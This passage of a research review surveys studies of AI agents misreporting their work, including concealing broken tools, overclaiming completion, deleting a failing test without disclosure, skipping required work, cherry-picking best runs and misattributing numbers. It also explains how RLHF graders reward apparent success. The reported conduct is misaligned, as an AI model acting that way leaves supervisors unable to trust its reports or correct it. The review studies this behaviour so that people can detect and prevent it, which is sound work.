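| The tool for reading the file is broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | That the file did not answer the question | 76.4% | 55–90% |
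| The file is unreadable, but a similar one sits beside it | That it answered from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | That the download failed | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download does not exist | That the download failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Agents also fabricated the missing file in 22.3% of the tasks with no download tool and in 45.0% of those where the document did not exist. The judge didn't count a file as a fabrication if the agent gave any hint, even inside the file, that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file when the document did not exist, but it scored zero because it consistently labelled the file as a substitute. Yet it concealed a very similar problem, a missing download tool, in 72.5% of cases.

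The wording of a request can make concealment more likely. Many of the tasks asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the share of answers that concealed the obstacle fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A supervisor may create the same problem by giving an agent a template with a box for the winning method but no box for reporting that the comparison could not be run.

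Telling the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything that went wrong, also reduced concealment by the same three models, from 63.8%, 83.3% and 77.5% to 25%, 50% and 30%. In slides for a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues describe a further test in which they gave the agent a tool for reporting failure. Concealment of a broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25%, but concealment of a missing download tool fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%. Clear instructions evidently don't always work as well as they did in the search game described earlier, where one added sentence eliminated every observed false verdict.

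Guo and colleagues formally define deception as a final report indicating more success than the log does. They accept that this can happen without any explicit aim to deceive, although the word "deception" in the paper's title sounds like a claim about motive.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Researchers designed all of these tasks, so the results can't show how often false claims reach people in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims in SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. The developers had chosen to log and share their sessions.

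Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave 435 reports within the study's scope. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful.

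Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the sampled reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. They don't offer the percentage as an estimate for the whole collection. They could not resolve some claims, and taking one report per session made some reports more likely to be selected than others.

A separate set of 339 claims shows what sort of claims go wrong. A user had challenged each one, and the agent had then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. The claims fell into four categories, whose shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim could belong to more than one.

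| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after passing 225 tests, but had sent its changes to a different place from the one the user was waiting on. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run. The user produced a trial run that had printed one. |
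| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported its new fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check belonged to the previous version. |

Wholly invented work is rare in this set. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Usually the agent had done real work but overstated what the work achieved. In the largest subgroup, with 110 claims, the agent said something was complete or correct when an identifiable part was missing.

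In one case, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added code to create them and, without confirming that the code worked, said that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every instruction to create a table because each block of instructions began with a comment.

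The figure for invented work may be too low, because the set includes only claims where a user noticed the problem. Users are much more likely to notice a database that still fails than a file that the agent never opened. A study that relied on complaints would probably have missed most of the overclaims in OverclaimBench.

Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps between an agent's message and the user's next one, so they leave out the time the user spent reading, checking and thinking. Sometimes the agent had to fix the work as well as the statement. The agent that had sent its changes to the wrong place still had to find the right one and deliver them.

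Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The false claims can't explain the whole difference, because software that doesn't work annoys users even when an agent describes it honestly. Yang and colleagues also used their categories to build an automated detector for unfaithful claims.

### How 37% and 2% can both be right

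Another study of SWE-chat found a much lower figure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) describes how Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, analysed about 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. The analysis found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions.

The figure comes almost entirely from SWE-chat, where the rate was 1.8% across 4,788 sessions. Among 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, it was 0.1%. The combined rate is closer to 1%. The samples differ in their developers, projects and mix of models, so the comparison can't show why Transluce's agents did better, but the gap is a reason not to assume that one workplace's rate applies to another.

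Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unfaithful claim, however minor. Reports in their sample contained about six claims each that they could confirm or refute. The 2% figure includes only misrepresentation that was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code now running in production or the concealed loss of user data. Transluce's researchers also took care to avoid false alarms. They had one AI model judge the sessions and another argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it.

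Transluce's published judging instructions include an example that the two standards would probably treat differently. An agent had added a link to a website's navigation menu and listed the link's presence there under "Verified working", but it could not have seen the menu, which was behind a login page. Transluce counts this as overselling but not as severe, because the user could check it at a glance and nothing irreversible depended on it. Yang and colleagues would probably have counted it too, since the claim goes beyond what the records establish, so it would add to the 37% but not to the 2%.

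The studies also use different units. Yang and colleagues counted reports, while Transluce counted whole sessions, which can contain several reports. Counting sessions should make Transluce's rate higher, so the difference in units can't explain why that rate is so much lower. The threshold for severity probably accounts for most of the gap.

Suppose the training-method project produces ten weekly reports, the SWE-chat rates apply to each, and the reports are independent. On average, between three and four of the reports would contain an unfaithful claim, and there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one contained a severe misrepresentation. The first figure matters to a supervisor who plans to rely on details in the reports, but the second matters more if one bad report could lead to a serious mistake.

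### Whether the agent knew

None of these rates measures lying. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim without reference to intent, and Transluce instructs its judge that the test is not whether the agent "lied on purpose". Individual logs can provide evidence about intent, but that evidence is mixed.

In one of Transluce's cases, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It deleted a failing test and noted this in its reasoning just before it wrote to the user. It then told the user that the tests were converted, without mentioning the deletion. The note is strong evidence that the agent could have written an accurate report, but the log might look the same whether it omitted the deletion carelessly or deliberately.

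A different agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. After each one, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning. It then saved these choices in a document for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from. Transluce rates this as severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote. But the agent made the same mistake in its reasoning as in its report, so the log gives no sign that it knew the claims were false.

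Smyth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without flagging the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. They suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the one on the page. If so, its claim to have checked the proof was false, but not necessarily meant to hide the skipped check.

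These differences affect which remedy will work. A tool that fails more visibly might help an agent that mistook blank answers for real ones, but it would do little for an agent that saw the failure and left it out of the report.

### Whether the rates are falling

According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI has since trained models on tasks that they could not complete and rewarded them for admitting this. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models now include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

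The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced that training, but in OverclaimBench they still overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and gave a misleading report in 93.6%. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the figures might have been worse without it, and OpenAI had trained for impossible tasks, whereas the reviews were only long. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often models gave misleading reports of incomplete reviews.

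Evidence from real sessions is also inconclusive. In an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, Tang and colleagues attributed 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found to inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues note that this share had grown over time. But inaccurate self-reporting could have become less common even as its share grew, if agents improved faster in other ways than at describing their own work.

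These studies can't show a trend, because each used different models, tasks and definitions. A 2025 model concealed a broken tool in 62.5% of cases and a 2026 model overclaimed in 57.6% of its incomplete reviews, but the pressures to misreport were quite different. OverclaimBench leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and giving them the same five jobs would be a fairer comparison. Smyth and colleagues have kept the files private so that developers can't train future models on them, which should keep that comparison possible.

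## Reports that misdescribe real results

Most of the false claims that users challenged in Yang and colleagues' coding sessions overstated real work. This also happens in research reports, where it is harder to notice because every number in the report may also be in the agent's files.

An agent can mislead with real numbers by showing only the best ones, attaching a number to the wrong experiment, leaving out failed runs, or drawing a conclusion the experiment can't support.

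### The best of twenty runs

Selective reporting means presenting the favourable runs or analyses without saying how many others the agent tried. Suppose the new training method has no effect. Both it and the baseline average 84% accuracy, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The agent runs the new method 20 times during the week, with small changes to the settings that make no difference, and reports only the best run.

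One run is as likely to land below 84% as above it, but all 20 would land below it only about once in a million weeks. To find how far the best run gets ahead on average, let x be a run's distance from the average in points, φ(x) the height of the bell curve there, and Φ(x) the chance that a single run falls below x. For a run at x to be the best, the other 19 must all fall below it, and any of the 20 could be that run:

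expected lead of the best run = ∫ x × 20 × φ(x) × Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

Friday's report might read, "The new method reached 85.9%, against 84.0% for the baseline." The sentence is true, and the log contains a run with that score, but the method has no effect.

| Runs of the new method | Expected lead of the best run | Chance that the best run leads by at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.6 points | 4% |
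| 5 | 1.2 points | 11% |
| 8 | 1.4 points | 17% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 37% |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 68% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 90% |

The best run's lead grows slowly after the first few runs, so an agent can get an impressive result without hundreds of attempts. Picking the best run also inflates the results of methods that have a real effect. If the new method were really one point better, the best of 20 runs would show a gain of about 2.9 points, and if it were one point worse, the best run would still show a gain of about 0.9.

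Giving the baseline the same number of attempts removes the bias, because its best run would also score about 85.9%. But if the agent runs the baseline only twice, the better run averages 84.6%, and the new method is 1.3 points ahead only because it had more attempts.

Testing on several datasets protects the supervisor less than one might expect. If the agent makes 20 runs on each of three datasets and reports the best on each, its expected lead is 1.9 points on all three, and the result will appear to have replicated twice. If it had to report the same version of the method on every dataset, luck would partly cancel out and the expected lead would fall to about 1.1 points.

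Trying 20 settings is fine, since most methods need some tuning. The problem is using the same scores both to choose the winner and to measure it. More runs of the winning version would average 84%, like all the others. Adding "best of 20" to the report would also help, but the supervisor couldn't simply subtract 1.9 points. That correction is right if the settings make no difference, but if some really are better, part of the lead is real.

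### Agents that submitted their best runs

Something close to this happened in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover new machine-learning techniques on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to find an improvement that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had introduced SDPO in a recent paper that the agents had never seen.

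The agents achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Their write-ups made the results look better. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises Epoch's comparison of the write-ups with the agents' transcripts. The agents had made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

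Because the runs were nearly identical, most of the gap between the best and the average was luck. If the agents had compared 20 quite different ideas, the best might have been best for a good reason. The transcripts also showed that the agents were aware of what they were doing. That doesn't prove they meant to deceive anyone, but it does rule out that they had lost track of their own runs.

InnovationEval compared the agents with only one human innovation, so the 15% figure could be quite different for another innovation. The selection is likely to occur on other tasks too, because any task that rewards the highest score gives an agent a reason to keep running experiments and submit its luckiest result.

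### Papers that do not match the work behind them

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, set agents a wider range of research problems and graded the work as well as the paper. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed fifteen unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set out the conditions each follow-up would have to meet.

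Nine agents attempted all fifteen problems. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions, including the rule that every number in the paper it wrote must trace to an entry in its logs. It had no time limit. If it stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its work. It then submitted its paper, code and logs.

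An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times on whether it was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. Only 21 submissions passed the honesty check. One of those was also complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

All 21 papers that passed came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra with 11, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. A paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 criteria, but even if meeting 90% of them had been enough, only 31 papers would have passed, all from the same three agents. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a different AI judge was more lenient on a sample of the papers, so the exact pass rate deserves less weight than the pattern of failures.

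Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's verdicts criterion by criterion.

| What the integrity check asked | Share of verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
| Does the method in the paper match the code? | 52% |
| Do the reported numbers trace to recorded outputs? | 38% |
| Does the paper disclose what the agent held fixed? | 32% |
| Did the agent follow the method it had set out beforehand? | 27% |
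| Did the agent run what it claims to have run? | 26% |
| Does the paper give the baseline's results honestly? | 8% |
| Does the paper avoid selective reporting? | 5% |
| Did the agent compute its results rather than type them into the code? | 1% |
| Did the agent avoid passing off outside code as its own work? | 1% |

The typical failures were small. One agent wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten random starting points after running nine. Others described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed, or a model term that the final simulation never used. In each case the agent had done something similar to what it described.

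Six of the nine agents produced no paper that passed, even though they had a full list of requirements. In the search game described earlier, one added sentence was enough. Following one rule about one action is probably easier than keeping a long paper consistent with hundreds of files.

The low rate of selective reporting is hard to reconcile with InnovationEval's results, though the tasks partly explain it. About half of the fifteen problems were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so agents had no single score to raise. The judge may also have missed some cases. Lee and colleagues found that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, and the required records included plans written before the experiments and lists of attempted work. Without those, neither a judge nor a supervisor can count the runs an agent left out.

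### Real numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing submissions dishonest and found false claims of completed work in 68 of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the word "fabrication", which people often use for such failures, describes the wrong problem. They asked whether the unsupported numbers were missing from the agents' files or were there but belonged to something else.

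Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators could trace 158 of the other 211 to the experiment that the paper described. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that remained, 47 appeared in the agent's files for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than the papers as a whole. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

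This fault is misattribution, which means giving a number that exists in the files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The labelled papers contain several kinds:

| What the agent reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method | The fidelity of the baseline |
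| An average error over three random starting points | The error from one of them |
| An error of 0.144 for the control condition | The error of a different condition |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

Selective reporting can mislead a reader even when every sentence is true. A misattributed number can have the same effect, but it makes the sentence false. If the agent in the training-method project writes that the new method averaged 85.9% over 20 runs, when 85.9% was its best run, the supervisor ends up with the same wrong belief as before. This time, though, comparing the sentence with the log would reveal the error.

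The supervisor can also respond differently to misattribution than to fabrication. If an agent invented the 85.9%, there may be no experiment behind it, and the supervisor has reason to doubt everything else the agent wrote. If the agent copied it from the wrong row, the right figure is probably in the same file, and the error takes a minute to correct. To prevent such mistakes, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into reports directly from labelled result files, though this would not stop an agent from making results up.

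Checking that a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files is a poor test, because misattributed numbers appear there by definition. Checking which run produced the number is much better, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that tries to do this.

The evidence against fabrication is weaker than it looks. The researchers also took numbers from the papers and shifted each one by seven in its last decimal place, making it certainly wrong. 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files, because the files contain so many numbers. An agent that made up plausible results might therefore leave almost the same pattern as one that mixed up real ones.

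The better evidence for misattribution is where the matches were found. A reported fidelity that belongs to the baseline in the same experiment looks like a mix-up, while a multiplier that matches only a timing could easily be a coincidence. Many of the examples are of the first kind, so misattribution is probably common, but "four in five" is best treated as an upper estimate of how often agents mix up their results. The 6 missing numbers aren't clearly inventions either, since an agent may have calculated some of them while writing and never saved them.

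The hand-labelling also covered only numbers, so it can't show whether an agent that claimed ten random starting points but used nine had miscounted or had deliberately misreported the number.

Earlier systems may have fabricated results more often. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, though they want to distinguish between the two faults. They also point out that people make similar mistakes. An automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology found at least one inconsistency in around half of the papers.

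The careless mix-ups that remain in finished reports may make a method look better more often than worse, because an agent has a reason to recheck a disappointing number but not a pleasing one. Without this selective checking, mix-ups should hurt a method as often as they help it.

### Failures left off the page

Omitting failed runs can mislead a supervisor more than reporting only the best run. Suppose that 14 of the 20 runs of the new method finish with an average accuracy of 86%, while the other six go wrong during training and end at 10%. The agent treats those six as crashes and reports that the method averages 86%, two points better than the baseline. That is true of the 14 runs, but the average over all 20 is 63.2%. A supervisor who knew this would want the instability fixed before anybody used the method.

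Sometimes a run fails for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a full disk, and leaving it out is correct. But the agent can bias the results if it decides which runs were faulty after seeing their scores. If the method has no effect and the agent discards the worst five of 20 ordinary runs as anomalies, the remaining 15 will score about 0.4 points above the true average. The supervisor can judge the decision only if the report mentions the discarded runs and gives the reason.

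An agent may also leave out a failure that it hasn't noticed. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch program included those families at only one size. The agent then built a completion checker from the launcher's list, and the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Four planned experiments weren't on that list, so the checker couldn't detect that they were missing. The agent still trusted the checker in later reviews.

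Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 runs and found that agents had accepted their own work on too little evidence in 58 of them. In 21, the agent had replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal, without permission. Such cuts can be sensible when time is short, but a faithful report would disclose them. Otherwise, the supervisor will mistake the result of the smaller project for the result of the one they assigned.

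Reports can also easily leave out bad reviews. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished conference paper. The agents used several AI tools to review their drafts. One agent's paper went through ten rounds of self-review without an acceptance. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

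The recommendation was real, but a supervisor who read about it without learning of the repeated rejections would think much better of the work than the human experts did. They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

### Conclusions wider than the experiment

An agent can run an experiment properly, report every run, and still claim too much in its conclusion. Suppose a new method wins on two datasets of photographs, and the agent concludes that "the new method improves training." That claim also covers text, larger models and longer runs, none of which the agent tested. The supervisor may act on the conclusion rather than on the results above it, especially with only an hour to read.

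An agent can make the same mistake with negative findings. Suppose it runs each method five times and the new one scores 0.3 points higher on average. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 0.9 points worse to 1.5 points better. The agent can truthfully report that it found no clear difference, but if it reports that the method has no effect, the supervisor may abandon a method that could be 1.5 points better.

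AI agents appear to misdescribe real results fairly often. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers a study of 936 AI agents that chose their own hypotheses and published 936 studies over 12 weeks. The study found that agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code when evaluation relied on the manuscript's text alone.

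The same study contains evidence in the agents' favour. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human preprints for how well the claims fitted the evidence. The agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, and commonly withdrew mistaken claims in public before publication. One agent posted a correction to its own headline immediately, explaining that such a thing "should not sit unshared". But a paper can seem careful to someone who reads only the text even when its code contains an error, so a good calibration score doesn't show that the claims are right.

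In one run that Lee and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but lost when the agent fitted the method to the full dataset. The method also did worse on all three new materials that the agent tried. A report of the first result alone would have been true, and could have supported a claim that the method was an improvement. The agent instead acknowledged the shortfalls and wrote the paper around them. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to meet the scientist's goals, but the paper gave a supervisor what they would need to decide whether the work should continue.

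Qualifications can make a conclusion harder to understand instead of more precise. According to R&D World, David Africa, one of the human reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, found the agent's writing "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done and found. If an agent qualifies every sentence equally, a supervisor with an hour to read can't tell a routine caution from the one limitation that should change the decision.

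## Why training rewards reports that look good, and attempts to reward honest ones

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second model that imitates human judgements, but the score can reflect only what the grader checks. If the grader reads only the agent's final message, and not the record of its work, an agent that falsely but convincingly claims to have finished the task gets the same score as one that finished it.

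According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

### What a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has failed at its task and must report on it. The grader gives 1 for a claim of success it believes, 0.3 for an honest admission of failure, and 0 for a claim of success it recognizes as false. If the grader catches a fraction d of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − d on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever d is below 0.7. So even if the grader catches two out of three false claims, training still favors them over honest admissions.

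The grader could also take away a point for each false claim it catches. A false claim then earns (1 − d) − d on average, and pays only while the grader catches fewer than 35%. In general, if admitting failure earns a and a detected false claim costs c, false claims pay as long as

d < (1 − a) ÷ (1 + c)

| Reward for admitting failure | Detection needed with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 6 |
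|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

A high reward for admitting failure and a heavy penalty for false claims both have drawbacks, although the bottom right of the table, which combines them, looks best. Suppose training also subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward for the effort of a serious attempt. If admitting failure earns 0.3, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 14%. If it earns 0.9, no attempt is worthwhile, and the agent learns to give up at once. Heavy penalties cause trouble when the grader makes mistakes. With a penalty of 6, the agent earns more by denying its own successes if the grader wrongly rejects more than one true claim in ten.

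The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. Suppose it fails in 60 training attempts, claims success in 30 of them and admits failure in the other 30. If the grader catches a fifth of the false claims but doesn't penalize them, false claims earn an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for admissions. Training then makes false claims more likely, whether the agent invented them or misread its logs.

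### A grader who sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and choose the better one. In their model, the human sees only part of what happened, such as a log, and forms a belief about the rest.

Each attempt then has a true value to the human and an apparent value, which is what the human would estimate from the visible part. Ordinary RLHF treats the human as having seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent value. Write J for an agent's average true value, J_obs for its average apparent value, E⁺ for the average amount by which the human overestimates its attempts, and E⁻ for the average amount by which the human underestimates them. Then

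J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent with the truly best one. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better (higher J_obs) and the human overestimates it more (higher E⁺). It shows overjustification if it reduces the human's underestimate (lower E⁻) but does worse work as a result (lower J).

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user and a hidden one −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. When the log is blank, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install the software, which is worth 0. The blank log therefore scores −1.2 and the honest error message −5, so training favours hiding the message. The blank log would score worse only if the user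 put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In simulations of such a case, agents stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning. Spending the full hour on the past week would tell the adviser more about it, but the project would suffer, even if everything the student said was true. An agent on the training-method project would do the same if it spent Thursday writing a forty-page appendix instead of tuning the baseline.

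The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, if RLHF produces an agent that isn't truly the best, and would not have chosen the best one, the resulting agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. This agent has a higher J_obs than the best agent and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

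The theorem doesn't predict how large either failure will be. Both would disappear if the human reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, much as the supervisor in the cheap-talk model subtracts a known bias. During training, a grader seldom knows exactly how the agent behaves, and that behaviour keeps changing.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on people. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. During training, automatic scores replaced human judgement. The scores for the story questions came from either a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or a more general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. A program got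 full marks if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

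| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The programs had become harder to read but better at passing simple tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its code was tidy enough for evaluators to find the mistake. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled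 people far less often.

Later work has weakened these findings. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. When they reproduced the original set-up, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

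Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward model, and without human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts were cut off and that programs had to fit a tight length limit, which might by itself have made the code dense, but they did not retrain the model for that task. They report that the original paper's first author explained that the reward model's restricted view followed earlier research, in which human judges couldn't read the whole story either.

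The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does to a chatbot, because a developer would normally give the reward model the story. They are a better guide to what happens when an agent cannot find the right answer and the grader cannot see the source. Such an agent can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. A supervisor who reads the Friday page without opening the record is in nearly the same position as the reward model without the story, at least whenever the agent is stuck.

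### Two agents that give the same answers

A developer might try to avoid this by training only on questions with known answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that might not be enough.

Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and humans choose a sequence by watching the predicted videos. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that somebody will tamper with the camera. They asked how to train the system to report the tampering.

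The obvious method is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases simple enough for humans to be certain. But two different kinds of system would answer all of these questions correctly. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a human would conclude from the video. When the tampering is too clever for a human to spot, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

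The same thing can happen with questions about the training-method project:

| What happened | An agent that reports what it knows | An agent that reports what the supervisor would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The third dataset would not load, and the log shows the error | "It did not load" | "It did not load" |
| All ten runs finished, and the files are there | "Ten runs finished" | "Ten runs finished" |
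| The agent tuned the new method for 40 hours and the baseline for two, and the supervisor doesn't know that this matters | "The comparison was unfair" | "The comparison was fair" |

If only the first two rows appear in training, both agents score the same. When the supervisor makes mistakes, the scores favour the agent that copies the supervisor's beliefs over the one that reports what it knows. If the supervisor gets 20 of 1,000 training questions wrong, the agent that reports what it knows loses marks on those 20, while the copying agent loses none.

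Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the simulator, and they reject any training strategy for which they can think of a plausible failure. Simple repairs tend to fail this test. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding answers that are harder to predict or that vary more with the system's internal state, since a simulator ignores the hidden facts. But a simulator could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary as required without revealing anything about the hidden facts.

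### Do today's agents seek apparent success?

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that such rewards explain much of how current agents behave. His essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of a task and failed to mention problems. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency across many kinds of task to do whatever makes the agent look successful. He suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He doesn't think the agents are following a deliberate plan, and attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning.

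In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert some code to run asynchronously, so that other work could continue while one part waited. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another agent ran a set-up script on new machines, got error messages and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found the problem when he tried to use the machines.

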